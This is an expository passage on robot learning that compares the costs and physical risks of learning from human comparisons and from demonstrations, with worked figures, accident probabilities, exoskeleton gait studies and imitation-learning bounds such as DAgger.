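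Seven arms made about 580,000 grasps in roughly 800 robot hours, or one every five seconds per arm. The team kept human work low by choosing a task that the arms could repeat and check on their own. Each arm dropped what it had picked up back into the bin, and a program compared images to see whether the grasp had succeeded. People replaced the objects every four hours during the working day and left the arms alone at night and at weekends. Ibarz and colleagues mention that the ceiling lights sometimes switched off automatically at night, which left the images very dark.

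With only the stored grasps, the policy succeeded on 87% of attempts with new objects. With another 28,000 grasps, collected while the policy was training, it succeeded on 96%. These fresh grasps made up less than 5% of the data and, at five seconds each, took about 39 robot hours. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the fresh grasps helped the policy correct overoptimistic predictions about actions it had not tried. Fresh clips help a reward model in the same way.

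The 800 hours would have taken one arm 33 days of continuous running, or seven arms about five days. The collection spanned four months because the data came from several separate experiments. Running robots in parallel shortens the calendar time but does not reduce the robot hours, the wear or the number of resets. If 16 robots shared the 926 hours of the Atari example, they would finish in 58 hours.

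The attendant's wages are the exception, if one person can look after several robots. Google ran seven arms with one operator, a ratio that would cut the $6,700 wage bill to about $960. Manual resets limit how many robots one person can handle. In *ArmnetBench v0.1*, one operator supervised three cells. If an attempt takes 30 seconds and the operator's part another ten, three cells keep the operator busy for 30 of every 40 seconds, and a fourth would take up the remaining ten.

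### Comparisons and demonstrations priced side by side

These items can be put into a simple formula for each method:

comparisons = rollouts × (machine + attendant + reset + expected damage) + labels

demonstrations = recordings × (machine + operator + reset)

The rollouts include those for judging and for policy training. The second formula has no damage term because a competent operator seldom breaks the robot. This omission slightly favors demonstrations, since operators have accidents too.

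*Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports times for demonstrations and rollouts on the same four real tasks. Depending on the task, 50 demonstrations took operators between 1,957 and 3,141 seconds, and 60 rollouts without an operator at the controls took between 1,030 and 2,472 seconds. The averages were 50 seconds per demonstration and 28 per rollout. Training took about ten hours of computing time with either kind of data, so the comparison below leaves it out.

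The other inputs are assumptions. Labor costs $20 an hour, and the robot's purchase price comes to $2 per hour of use. A reset takes ten seconds of both the person's and the robot's time. Breakage costs 57 cents an hour, as estimated above, and one attendant watches one robot.

| Cost per trial (cents) | Rollout | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Attendant or operator | 15.6 | 27.8 |
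| Reset | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Expected damage | 0.4 | – |
| Total | 23.7 | 36.7 |

A single rollout is therefore cheaper than a single demonstration, mostly because it takes less time. Labels are also cheap. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons at four seconds each cost $16.

Which method is cheaper depends on how many trials each needs. If 200 demonstrations are enough, they cost $73. An on-policy learner that makes 4,000 rollouts costs $962 including labels, about 13 times as much. With a replay buffer and 400 rollouts, the cost is $110, and with 60 rollouts it is $30. The two methods cost the same at about 240 rollouts. Free labels would raise that number only to about 310.

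After the number of rollouts, the largest factor is the person's time, which makes up almost 90% of the cost of each rollout. If the robots reset their own scenes and one attendant watches seven of them, a rollout costs less than six cents, and the break-even point rises from 240 rollouts to about 1,000. This saving doesn't apply to demonstrations, because each robot needs its own operator while it records. The 4,000 on-policy rollouts would still cost more than three times as much as the demonstrations.

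The number of recordings needed is just as uncertain. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) writes that expense is probably the biggest drawback of recording demonstrations by remote control, and understands that only a fraction of the recordings end up useful for training. If half the recordings are unusable, 200 good demonstrations cost $147, and comparisons are cheaper up to about 550 rollouts.

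Damage adds little to the cost in this example because the robot is small and easy to repair. For a humanoid that breaks down once every 24 hours of operation and costs $1,000 to repair, expected damage is 32 cents per rollout, more than all the other costs combined. For a car on a public road, the estimate would also have to include injuries to people.

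## Why exploration under comparison feedback can be dangerous

Unsafe exploration, the harm that a learner's trials can do, includes both recoverable and irreversible failures. A household robot learning to put away crockery might drop a cup or swing its arm into someone's face. Dropping the cup is recoverable because someone can sweep up the pieces and hand the robot another one, but hitting the person is irreversible because no later improvement in the policy undoes the injury. An average cost per rollout works reasonably well for damage to cups and motors, but it hides the fact that injuries can't be undone.

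### Why the average cost misleads

Suppose the robot breaks a $5 cup in 2% of its rollouts and injures someone in one rollout in a million, and an insurer values the injury at $100,000. The broken cups and the injuries each cost an average of 10 cents per rollout, so the two risks look identical in a cost formula.

Over 400 rollouts, the robot will break about eight cups, which will cost around $40 and rarely less than $10 or more than $70. Injuries also average $40 per training run, but no run actually costs that amount, because somebody is hurt in 0.04% of runs and nobody is hurt in the rest. The average also doesn't show who bears the cost, and the injured person is usually not the one who saves money on training.

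The probability of at least one accident is more informative. If each rollout causes an accident with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n rollouts pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

P(at least one accident in n rollouts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the 60, 400 and 4,000 rollouts from the earlier cost example and to the 580,000 grasps by Google's seven arms.

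| Rollouts | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| 400 | 33% | 3.9% | 0.04% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 33% | 0.4% |
| 580,000 | about 100% | about 100% | 44% |

An on-policy algorithm that needs ten times as many rollouts is therefore more dangerous as well as more expensive. If 1 in 10,000 rollouts causes an accident, the chance of at least one accident rises from about 4% to 33%.

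A record without accidents is weak evidence that p is small. If the true rate were 1 in 134, a robot would still have a 5% chance of completing 400 rollouts without an accident. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million accident-free rollouts, and the policy would have to stay the same throughout.

The chance of an accident per rollout, p, changes as the policy changes during training. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000 for the first 100 rollouts and 1 in 100,000 for the next 300. The chance of at least one accident is then about 10%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the first 100 rollouts.

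### Dangers that other trial-and-error learners share

Any learner that starts from an untrained policy has to go through these risky early rollouts, whether people compare its movements or a formula scores them. Training the policy on demonstrations first helps in both cases.

A reward model fitted only to human comparisons has no information about collisions until somebody has judged a clip of one, or of something similar such as a near miss. The robot therefore has to do something dangerous before the model can learn that it is bad, unless the clip comes from elsewhere, such as the learned simulator used in a method called ReQueST. Engineers can avoid this by adding hand-written penalties for the accidents they foresee. These penalties still apply only after an accident happens, but engineers can write them before the robot has ever moved.

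Many preference methods choose questions according to how uncertain the reward model's predictions are. This is harmless when a program picks from clips already recorded during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, but dangerous when the choice of question determines what the machine does next. Predictions are most uncertain for behaviour unlike anything people have judged, which includes most dangerous behaviour. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) therefore recommends defining a "region of avoidance", a set of trajectories that the system should not show to the user, and excluding it from the search for informative questions. Reinforcement learning algorithms that give a bonus for novelty have the same problem, even without a human judge.

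A policy can also exploit errors in any score. *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) counts this in favour of comparisons, because badly written scores often reward undesirable actions. People can indeed recognise reckless behaviour that no engineer thought to penalise. However, a learned reward model is likely to be least accurate about severe accidents, where errors matter most. Clips of these accidents are scarce because everyone involved tries to prevent them, so the model's estimate of how bad they are is a guess. A similar gap in early clips of Pong led only to an endless volley, but a robot working next to people could do much more harm.

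### What a preference leaves out

One danger comes from comparisons themselves, because a preference for clip A over clip B does not mean that either is safe. Suppose a robot hands someone a cup of hot coffee in both clips, and spills a little on the person's hand in A and a lot in B. People will choose A. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the clips' scores, so this answer fits two good clips as well as two terrible ones and does not show where acceptable behaviour begins.

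People may also prefer the more dangerous clip. A car that passes very close to a cyclist arrives sooner, and if the cyclist happens not to wobble, the clip shows a quick, uneventful journey.

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, argue that aligning a policy with preferences is not enough for this reason. Their method, PreSa, asks people which clip in each pair performs the task better and whether each clip is safe, so the preferred clip can be labeled "unsafe". Training makes the actions in safe clips more likely than they are under a reference policy, and those in unsafe clips less likely. PreSa treats this as a constraint that the policy must satisfy while fitting the preferences.

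PreSa learns only from fixed recordings and fits no separate models of reward or cost. Gong and colleagues left these models out because errors in them accumulate in long control tasks and impair the policy. They report that PreSa learned safe, high-scoring policies from both synthetic and real human feedback, and outperformed offline methods that had access to the true rewards and costs.

Safety labels supply the missing boundary between safe and unsafe behavior, but they still require unsafe examples. A fixed dataset contains such examples only if something went wrong during recording, in a simulator or in reality. PreSa's advantage is that its own learner causes no new accidents during training.

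### Why severe failures look too cheap

Learning a numerical safety limit from comparisons raises a more technical problem. Safe reinforcement learning usually maximises a reward while keeping the average total cost of a rollout, such as the number of collisions, below a threshold. If nobody can write down a suitable cost, engineers can fit one to human judgments by reversing the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the clip with the lower cost is more likely to win. A label of "safe" or "unsafe" then works like a comparison with an imaginary rollout whose cost is exactly at the threshold.

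Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, found that this approach underestimates risk. The limit applies to average cost, which depends on how large the costs are, while comparisons mainly determine their order. This matters when costs are heavy-tailed, meaning that most rollouts have low costs and a few have very high ones. Safety costs are often heavy-tailed because one failure leads to others. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in a position to hit another.

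Suppose the threshold for average cost is 5. Nine rollouts have a cost of 2 each and a tenth has a cost of 60, so the average is 7.8 and the policy is too dangerous. A learned model assigns 2 to each of the nine and 12 to the tenth. It puts every pair in the right order and correctly classifies the tenth rollout as unsafe, but its average is only 3, so training accepts the policy. More comparisons of these rollouts would hardly correct the mistake, because with a gap of 10 the formula already gives the right answer a probability of 99.995%, and widening the gap to the true 58 would barely improve the fit.

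The proposed remedy changes how the model learns from rollouts that people have labelled unsafe. On the learned scale the threshold is zero, and the usual penalty for an unsafe rollout with learned cost C is:

−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−C)))

Li and colleagues replace C with C − δ, where δ is the width of a "dead zone" above the threshold. An unsafe rollout then needs a learned cost well above the threshold before its penalty becomes small. With δ at 1, the penalty for a rollout with a learned cost of 1 is 0.69 instead of 0.31, and the fitting pushes its cost upwards almost twice as strongly. This stretches the upper end of the cost distribution and raises the estimated average. If δ is too large, the policy becomes overcautious, so the method adjusts δ during training until the predicted share of unsafe rollouts matches the share in the labels.

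The team tested this on six simulated robot tasks. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the final policy exceeded the cost limit on five of them. With the dead zone and a second change that spreads the learned costs further apart, it stayed below the limit on all six. The differences were largest in three navigation tasks, in which each collision adds 1 to the cost:

| Task | Cost limit | Ordinary Bradley-Terry model | With the changes |
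|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push a box to a target | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Press the right button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The safer policies scored between 3% and 22% lower on the tasks themselves. A competing method that learned a yes-or-no cost was much too cautious. It had only 8 collisions in the first task but earned a quarter of the reward.

These experiments don't closely match training on a real robot. A program answered the questions using the true costs, so it made no mistakes, and each method could ask 20,000 questions, nearly 29 times as many as Christiano and colleagues used per robot task. The limit is also lenient and applies only to the average. In the first task, a policy counts as safe if it averages no more than 20 collisions per 1,000-step episode. The dead zone improves the estimate of the average cost, but a limit on the average still allows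 an occasional disaster if the other rollouts have low enough costs.

When the team fitted the cost model only to data collected in advance, without new rollouts, the policy exceeded the cost limit in both tasks where they tried this, with costs of 22.7 against a limit of 20 and 37.5 against a limit of 35. It stayed within the limit only after they added labels on rollouts from the policy during training, and on a physical robot those rollouts would have involved real collisions.

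### Limiting what the machine can try

Engineers can also add a filter that changes a policy's unsafe commands before they reach the motors. Cosner and colleagues did this on a four-legged robot with a control barrier function, which is positive when the robot is in a safe state and falls to zero at the edge of the safe set. The filter alters any command that would make the function fall too fast.

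For instance, suppose the function is the robot's distance from a person in metres, minus 0.5, and it may fall by no more than its current value each second. Then, whatever speed the policy outputs, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres a second when it is 2.5 metres away. At 0.6 metres the limit is 0.1 metres a second, and at half a metre the robot has to stop.

In Cosner and colleagues' system, people's judgments only adjust how cautious the filter is. After each set of trials, a person compares the robot's performance and separately labels each setting as safe or unsafe. The filter's guarantee depends on a model of the robot and on its sensors, so the team used versions of the filter that allow for measurement errors and disturbances. Combining these allowances can make a robot extremely cautious, and the team acknowledges that engineers often give up some of the formal guarantee to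 get useful behaviour. A filter also protects only against dangers that somebody has expressed as a function. One that keeps the crockery robot away from people's faces would not stop it from putting a cracked glass back in the cupboard.

Another option is to restrict trials to settings predicted to be safe. Let m be the predicted score of a setting, u the uncertainty of the prediction, and b the boundary below which behaviour is unacceptable. A pessimistic rule allows a trial only if m − λu is above b, where λ is a positive number that the engineers choose. An optimistic rule allows it if m + λu is above b. If m is −0.1, u is 0.5, b is 0 and λ is 0.45, the pessimistic value is −0.325 and the optimistic one is 0.125, so only the optimistic rule allows the trial.

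The pessimistic rule must start from settings that engineers already know to be safe and work outwards, so it may never reach some good ones. The optimistic rule learns which settings are unsafe partly by trying them. As Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) explain in *ROIAL*, safe exploration methods treat every unsafe action as catastrophic, which is overly conservative when an occasional bad trial is tolerable. The choice depends on whether failures are recoverable, and only the pessimistic rule is defensible when a failure could mean hitting a person.

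### When the judge is inside the machine

All of these safeguards are hard to apply to powered exoskeletons. The Atalante, made by the French company Wandercraft, has twelve motorised joints and moves the legs of people who cannot walk. Only the wearer can feel whether a gait is comfortable, so every gait has to be tried on a person rather than judged from a recording. Demonstrations are little help, because someone with paralysed legs cannot show the machine how to walk.

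Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) introduced the CoSpar method for this device in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*. Three able-bodied people each made 20 walks with step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After each walk, they said whether they preferred it to the previous one, and they could also ask for longer or shorter steps. One of them then repeated the procedure twice with two gait features varying at once. The method tries gaits that the wearer might like best, given the answers so far, so it gradually stops offering disliked ones. After five walks, it had considerably narrowed the range of promising step lengths for all three people.

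The main protection in this study was that CoSpar could only choose gaits from a library. Engineers had computed these gaits in advance with a mathematical model and required each one to be dynamically stable, so a poor choice was meant to cause discomfort rather than a fall. The wearers also decided when to end each walk.

CoSpar becomes too slow when more than a few features vary. Its successor, LineCoSpar, searches one line of possible gaits at a time, each passing through the best gait found so far. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), Tucker, Cheng and colleagues used it to adjust six features for six able-bodied people who had never worn an exoskeleton. Each made 30 walks for learning and six for validation, in about an hour. The features stayed within narrow ranges, such as 6.5 to 7.5 centimetres for maximum step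 height, and the wearers started and stopped every walk themselves. In validation, they preferred the gait the method had chosen to a random one in 20 of 24 comparisons. Three of the four failures came from one person, so the method probably did not work for that wearer.

ROIAL maps a wearer's preferences over the whole range of gaits and chooses the trials expected to give the most information about them. This is riskier than searching for the best gait because it can repeatedly expose people to gaits they dislike. Li and colleagues therefore asked three non-disabled wearers to place each gait in one of four categories. The lowest was for gaits that felt unsafe or so uncomfortable that the wearer never wanted to repeat them, and ROIAL estimated which gaits belonged there and avoided them. Each wearer made 30 walks for learning and 10 for validation, and the learning walks covered less than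 2% of the 1,750 possible gaits.

The team used the optimistic rule with these wearers, with λ set to 0.45. In simulation, they had also tried the pessimistic rule, which led to fewer bad gaits. Its predictions about the remaining gaits were about as accurate as when the method could try any gait. Caution seems to have reduced accuracy little in simulation, so it is not obvious that the optimistic rule was worth the additional discomfort.

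Limiting a device's force can make exploration less dangerous. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, adjusted six settings of a 3.8-kilogram hip exoskeleton for five healthy people, with 20 comparisons in each run. Their method adds a bonus for uncertainty when it picks the next settings. The weight of this bonus fell by only about a tenth over a run, so the method still favoured exploration at the end. However, it could only try settings within a region that the team had marked as safe beforehand. The motors also produce at most 22 newton-metres of torque, and the team scaled the assistance to about 15, whereas a human hip produces up to about 100. A bad setting can be unpleasant, but the wearer's muscles are much stronger than the machine. Participants preferred the final settings to random ones about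 91% of the time.

None of these participants had paralysed legs, although the Atalante is intended for people who do. People with paralysed legs may prefer different gaits, as Tucker and colleagues note, and those with little feeling in their legs may not notice when a gait is straining them. Paralysed wearers also have fewer ways to recover from a bad gait. *Stabilization of Exoskeletons through Active Ankle Compensation* (2019) describes tests of the Atalante that used a 145-pound dummy because patients can often rescue a failing gait by moving their torso, which would have hidden faults in the controller. Engineers can use a dummy to test whether a gait is stable before anyone wears the machine, but they still need a person to test comfort.

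Wearers cannot reliably judge a gait before trying it. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022), whose *POLAR* software toolbox combines the three Atalante methods, recommend giving wearers' suggestions less weight than their comparisons. Someone may ask for a faster gait and then feel uncomfortable once the machine walks that way.

The three Atalante studies involved about 450 walks, including those for validation. Even if nobody was hurt, the true injury rate could still be 1 in 150, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no injuries in 450 walks. The case for the safety of these trials therefore rests mainly on the gait library and the wearer's ability to stop. But the library also prevents wearers from trying any gait outside it, even one they would find most comfortable.

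## What demonstrations avoid and what they do not

Demonstrations avoid the cost and danger of learner rollouts during training, because the learner never acts and a person controls every recorded movement. But somebody has to operate the robot to make the recordings, and the finished policy has to run on the robot before anyone knows whether it works.

Somebody still has to operate the robot to record the demonstrations, and the finished policy has to run on the robot before anyone knows whether it works.

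### The robot time that remains

Chen and colleagues recorded 200 hours of T-shirt folding, which would cost $4,400, not counting resets, at the rates assumed earlier of $20 an hour for labour and $2 an hour for the machine. A policy trained on those recordings with plain behaviour cloning still folded none of the crumpled shirts.

Engineers could not have predicted this from the error on the recordings, so they have to run the policy and count successes. The measured success rate is uncertain by roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of runs. Near a 50% success rate, *RoboLab* (2026) puts the margin at about 30 percentage points for 10 runs and 10 points for 100. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports that researchers typically compare manipulation policies with only 20 to 30 real trials because of the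 expense. At 25 trials, the margin is about 20 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that a team at the Toyota Research Institute uses 50 real rollouts for each task, policy and test condition. The team warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

Telling two policies apart takes even more runs. Engineers need about 356 runs of each policy to distinguish a 60% success rate from 70%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 24 cents each, the 712 runs cost about $170, more than twice the $73 for 200 demonstrations in the earlier example. If one run in 1,000 causes an accident, the chance of at least one accident in the 712 is 51%.

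Resets add work here, as they do in training. *ScaleEvals* (2026) tries to avoid them by letting policies play continuously with five to seven objects, which acrylic barriers keep within the robot's reach. This saves human effort but still requires the robot to move.

A policy trained from comparisons needs the same tests, so the tests give neither method an advantage. But because a cloned policy must be tested too, demonstrations only postpone the learner's first rollout. When the cloned policy acts, it faces a problem that did not exist while the operator was in control.

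### How small errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy folding a shirt puts the gripper slightly too far left, and the gripper closes on air instead of the sleeve. The operator rarely missed a sleeve, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do next, and the policy's next action is little better than a guess. That action may drag the shirt into an even less familiar position. The training error was small because it was measured only in situations the operator had reached.

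Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound on the damage:

extra cost of behaviour cloning ≤ T²ε

T is the number of steps in the task, and ε is the average probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert visits. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the robot does something useless. The extra cost is the policy's average total cost over a run minus the expert's.

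The bound contains T² because a longer task gives the policy more chances to make its first mistake and leaves more steps for that mistake to affect. In the worst case, the policy never recovers. If ε is 0.0001 and T is 500, which is a 50-second task at ten steps a second, then T²ε is 250,000 × 0.0001 = 25. A policy that disagrees with the expert once in 10,000 steps can therefore waste an average of 25 steps out of 500.

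This worst case occurs if all the disagreements fall on the first step. An average disagreement rate of 0.0001 over 500 steps then means a 5% chance of a mistake on the first step. Losing all 500 steps in 5% of runs gives an average loss of 25 steps per run. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the average loss is about 12 steps. In both cases, about 95% of runs are perfect and the other 5% go badly.

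### The expert labels the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers first clone a policy from ordinary demonstrations and then let it act. An expert looks at each situation the policy reached and supplies the action they would have taken. The engineers add these labels to the original recordings, retrain the policy on everything, and repeat. After a few rounds, the data includes examples of what to do when the gripper has closed on air, because the policy has made that mistake and the expert has supplied an action for it.

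The bound for a policy trained this way is roughly:

extra cost with DAgger ≤ uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error in the situations that the learner visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the main term is just Tε, or 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05 in the example. The difference grows with the length of the task:

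| Steps in the task | T²ε (behaviour cloning) | Tε (DAgger, with u = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 25 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.5 |

The comparison of 25 with 0.05 favors DAgger. It leaves out the constant, which may well be larger than 0.05, and the guarantee requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT. It also assumes the same ε for both methods, although the learner's situations are often harder to learn than the expert's. Even if DAgger's error rate were 100 times higher, though, the main term would be 5, still less than 25.

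Most of the advantage depends on u. An expert who takes over after a missed sleeve needs a few steps to grasp it again, so u is small. If the robot has dropped a glass, even the best expert cannot recover, so u can be as large as T and the bound goes back to 25. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that DAgger cannot improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case. In theory, therefore, learner rollouts help most when mistakes are recoverable, which is also when the rollouts are least dangerous.

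### When cloning escapes the quadratic penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that long tasks need not require as much data as the T² suggests. The older analysis bounds the error at each step and then assumes that a single error can ruin the rest of the run. They instead bound the difference between the learner's whole trajectories and the expert's. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the extra cost then grows like:

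R × ln(number of candidate policies) / n

R is the highest possible total cost of a run, and n is the number of demonstrations. If only the final fold counts, R is 1 and the penalty does not depend on how many steps the folding takes. If every step can cost 1, R equals the number of steps, T, and the penalty grows linearly with T.

The result requires measuring error by the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. It also requires that the same network control every step and be able to represent the expert's policy. Under these conditions, expert labels on learner rollouts bring no general improvement. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the cloned policies did not get worse relative to the expert as tasks got longer. However, the experts in these tests were trained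 policies, and a network can imitate another network more exactly than it can imitate a person.

If a human operator sees or feels things that the robot's sensors do not pick up, no policy based on those sensors can reproduce the operator's choices. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that expert labels on the learner's own trajectories can help when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. With these labels, the learner only needs to represent how good each action would be if the expert took over afterwards, which can be much simpler than the expert's policy. Without the labels, no method can rely on that alone. In their simulated control tasks, the benefit was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

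Robot actions are also continuous, unlike the button presses in Atari games. A policy can press exactly the same button as an expert, but it will always put a gripper a fraction of a millimetre away from where the expert would. If each step enlarges the error by 2%, an initial 0.01 millimetres becomes 20 centimetres after 500 steps. If each step instead shrinks the existing error by 2%, the total never exceeds half a millimetre, even when every step adds a new error of 0.01 millimetres.

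*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learner's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task even when the machine and the expert are both stable. The proof uses two machines whose demonstrations look too similar to tell apart. Each expert's policy keeps its own machine stable but would destabilise the other, so a learner that imitates closely risks imitating the wrong expert. This result applies to simple, smooth policies that choose one action at a time. If the machine itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary trajectories can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

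Foster and colleagues' simulated walker, which also had continuous actions, shows that these are worst cases. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways to prevent the exponential growth without letting the learner act. In action chunking, the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries them out before using new observations. This works if the machine is stable by itself, as an arm often is when a low-level controller pulls it towards each commanded position. For less stable machines, engineers can add small random disturbances while the expert is in control, so that the recordings include the expert's corrections. On a simulated running robot, sufficiently strong disturbances worked about as well as DAgger-like methods. On a simulated humanoid, adding disturbances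 was more reliable than those methods, partly because the learner's own rollouts were so poor.

Compounding error is therefore a weaker argument against demonstrations than the classical bound suggests. But deliberately disturbing a real vehicle has its own risks, and the disturbances cover only small departures from the expert's path. A policy that strays far from that path still needs examples of how to get back.

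### Corrections put the learner back in control

DAgger finds those examples by letting the learner make mistakes, which on a physical machine brings back the learner rollouts that demonstrations were supposed to avoid. The expert can control some of the steps, especially in early rounds, but the more steps the expert controls, the more the data resembles ordinary demonstrations and the less DAgger helps.

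Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that this sharing of control can itself be unsafe. At each step, the original method randomly carries out either the expert's action or the learner's. A driver whose steering takes effect only some of the time may overcorrect. In their variant, the learner drives until the person decides to take over, and the person keeps control until the car is safe again. This variant records expert actions only during these recoveries.

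Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Training began with cloning from 10,000 human actions, followed by five rounds of up to 2,000 more for each method. In the final tests, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit a simulated car once. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The cloned and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre, so the difference between one collision and none means little, though six road departures are harder to attribute to chance. The learner needed the attention of two people, a safety driver in the car throughout and a second person who supplied the expert actions with another steering wheel. Kelly and colleagues warn against using the method where a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

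Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, try to reduce the strain of constant supervision by showing people the learner's predicted path, so that they can take over before danger arises. The learner still controls the machine unless someone takes over.

Labelling a recording afterwards is less hectic but can produce worse data. A 50-second rollout at ten steps a second contains 500 situations, and the expert has to name an action for each one without seeing its effect. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) reports a pilot study in which ten people taught a real robot to separate one object from a cluster. With 60 trajectories, policies trained on DAgger-style labels succeeded 40% of the time, and those trained on remote-controlled demonstrations 60%.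 The participants' corrections were often inconsistent. For tasks that people can perform by feel but not describe step by step, ordinary demonstrations may be better, even though they don't cover the situations that the learner's mistakes lead to.

### People who cannot show what they want

All of these methods need someone who can perform the task through the robot's controls. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, tested what happens when that is difficult. Fifteen people, six with experience in robotics, taught a Fetch robot to reach a target with its seven-jointed arm while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. They controlled the arm from a keyboard.

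Each person trained the robot with two methods. Inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a score that would explain the demonstrations and then trains a policy to maximise it, received five demonstrations. DemPref received one demonstration and 15 comparisons.

DemPref assumes that the score is a weighted sum of a few features, such as the gripper's distance from the target and its height above the table. The demonstration makes some weights more plausible than others:

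P(weights | demonstration) ∝ exp(β × score of the demonstration under those weights)

A large β means the system assumes the person is skilled. Each comparison then narrows the weights further, and the system chooses questions that rule out as many candidate weights as possible. Combining the two methods makes sense because a 500-step demonstration with a seven-jointed arm contains 3,500 joint commands, whereas a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information. A clumsy demonstration can still roughly indicate the goal, and comparisons can correct the details. In simulation, the system learned as much from one demonstration and ten comparisons as from 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task.

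After training in simulation with each learned score, the real robot made three movements per method for the participants to judge. They rated the DemPref robot significantly better at the task and preferred that system for future training (p = 0.02 for both), but did not find it significantly easier to use. Several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question, or about 11 minutes for all 15.

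Many participants struggled to control the arm. Palan and colleagues had chosen the numbers of demonstrations and comparisons so that both methods would work about equally well with a simulated user, so poor human demonstrations probably explain part of the difference. They do not explain all of it, because in many cases the robot trained by inverse reinforcement learning did not reach for the target at all. It had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, which was closer in one of the tests than in training. More varied demonstrations might have prevented this. The study did not test behaviour cloning, so it does not show that comparisons would beat a cloned policy, but it does show that extra demonstrations can be a poor substitute for comparisons when the controls are awkward. In the simulated version of this reaching task, DemPref learned more slowly when it started with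 three demonstrations instead of one.

People who can demonstrate a task well may still set a poor example. Palan and colleagues cite a driving study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they did. Recordings of these drivers would be easy to collect but would teach the car a style that its passengers dislike.

### Inherited speed and mistakes

Behaviour cloning copies whatever the operator did, including the operator's speed. Suppose an operator moves a sleeve at 10 centimetres a second because the remote control is hard to use. A policy that moved it at 15 would have a squared error of 25, so training would slow it down, even if it made an equally good fold in less time. If the operator pauses before each fold to check the camera image, the policy is trained to pause too.

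Policies can pick up human timing in subtler ways. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, studied human demonstrations of 90 simulated tasks. They could predict an operator's action best from what the robot had observed ten steps earlier. Policies designed to act on old observations did at least as well as policies with action chunking. This suggests that cloned policies learn human delays, though it does not measure how much slower the robot becomes.

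Mistakes carry over in the same way. If operators miss the sleeve on one grasp in ten, a policy that matches them perfectly will also miss one in ten. All the bounds above compare the learner with its demonstrator, so a learner with zero extra cost is only as good as its demonstrator. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) note in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that without information about which behaviour was better, no method can in general get much more out of the recordings than behaviour cloning does.

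On long tasks, averaging out an expert's occasional slips can take an enormous amount of data, according to Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. They consider an expert who takes a wrong action with probability η at each step, and a learner that should perform as well as the expert would without slips. If the learner has only recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs grows in the worst case like (1 − η)^−(T + 2), where T is the number of steps. For a 500-step task, slips on 1% of steps multiply the requirement by about 155, and slips on 2% multiply it by about 25,000.

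The requirement grows much more slowly if the same expert labels the learner's own rollouts, because a labeling error does not push the robot off course. The experiments supporting this theory used arithmetic and language models, so the figures may not apply to robots. In Laskey and colleagues' small simulated grid world, where 30% of the labels were random, demonstrations and DAgger averaged out the errors at a similar rate.

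Engineers can discard bad recordings or give them less weight, as Chen and colleagues did with the T-shirts, but they then need a way to judge quality. They can also let the cloned policy improve by practising on the robot, which again requires learner rollouts.

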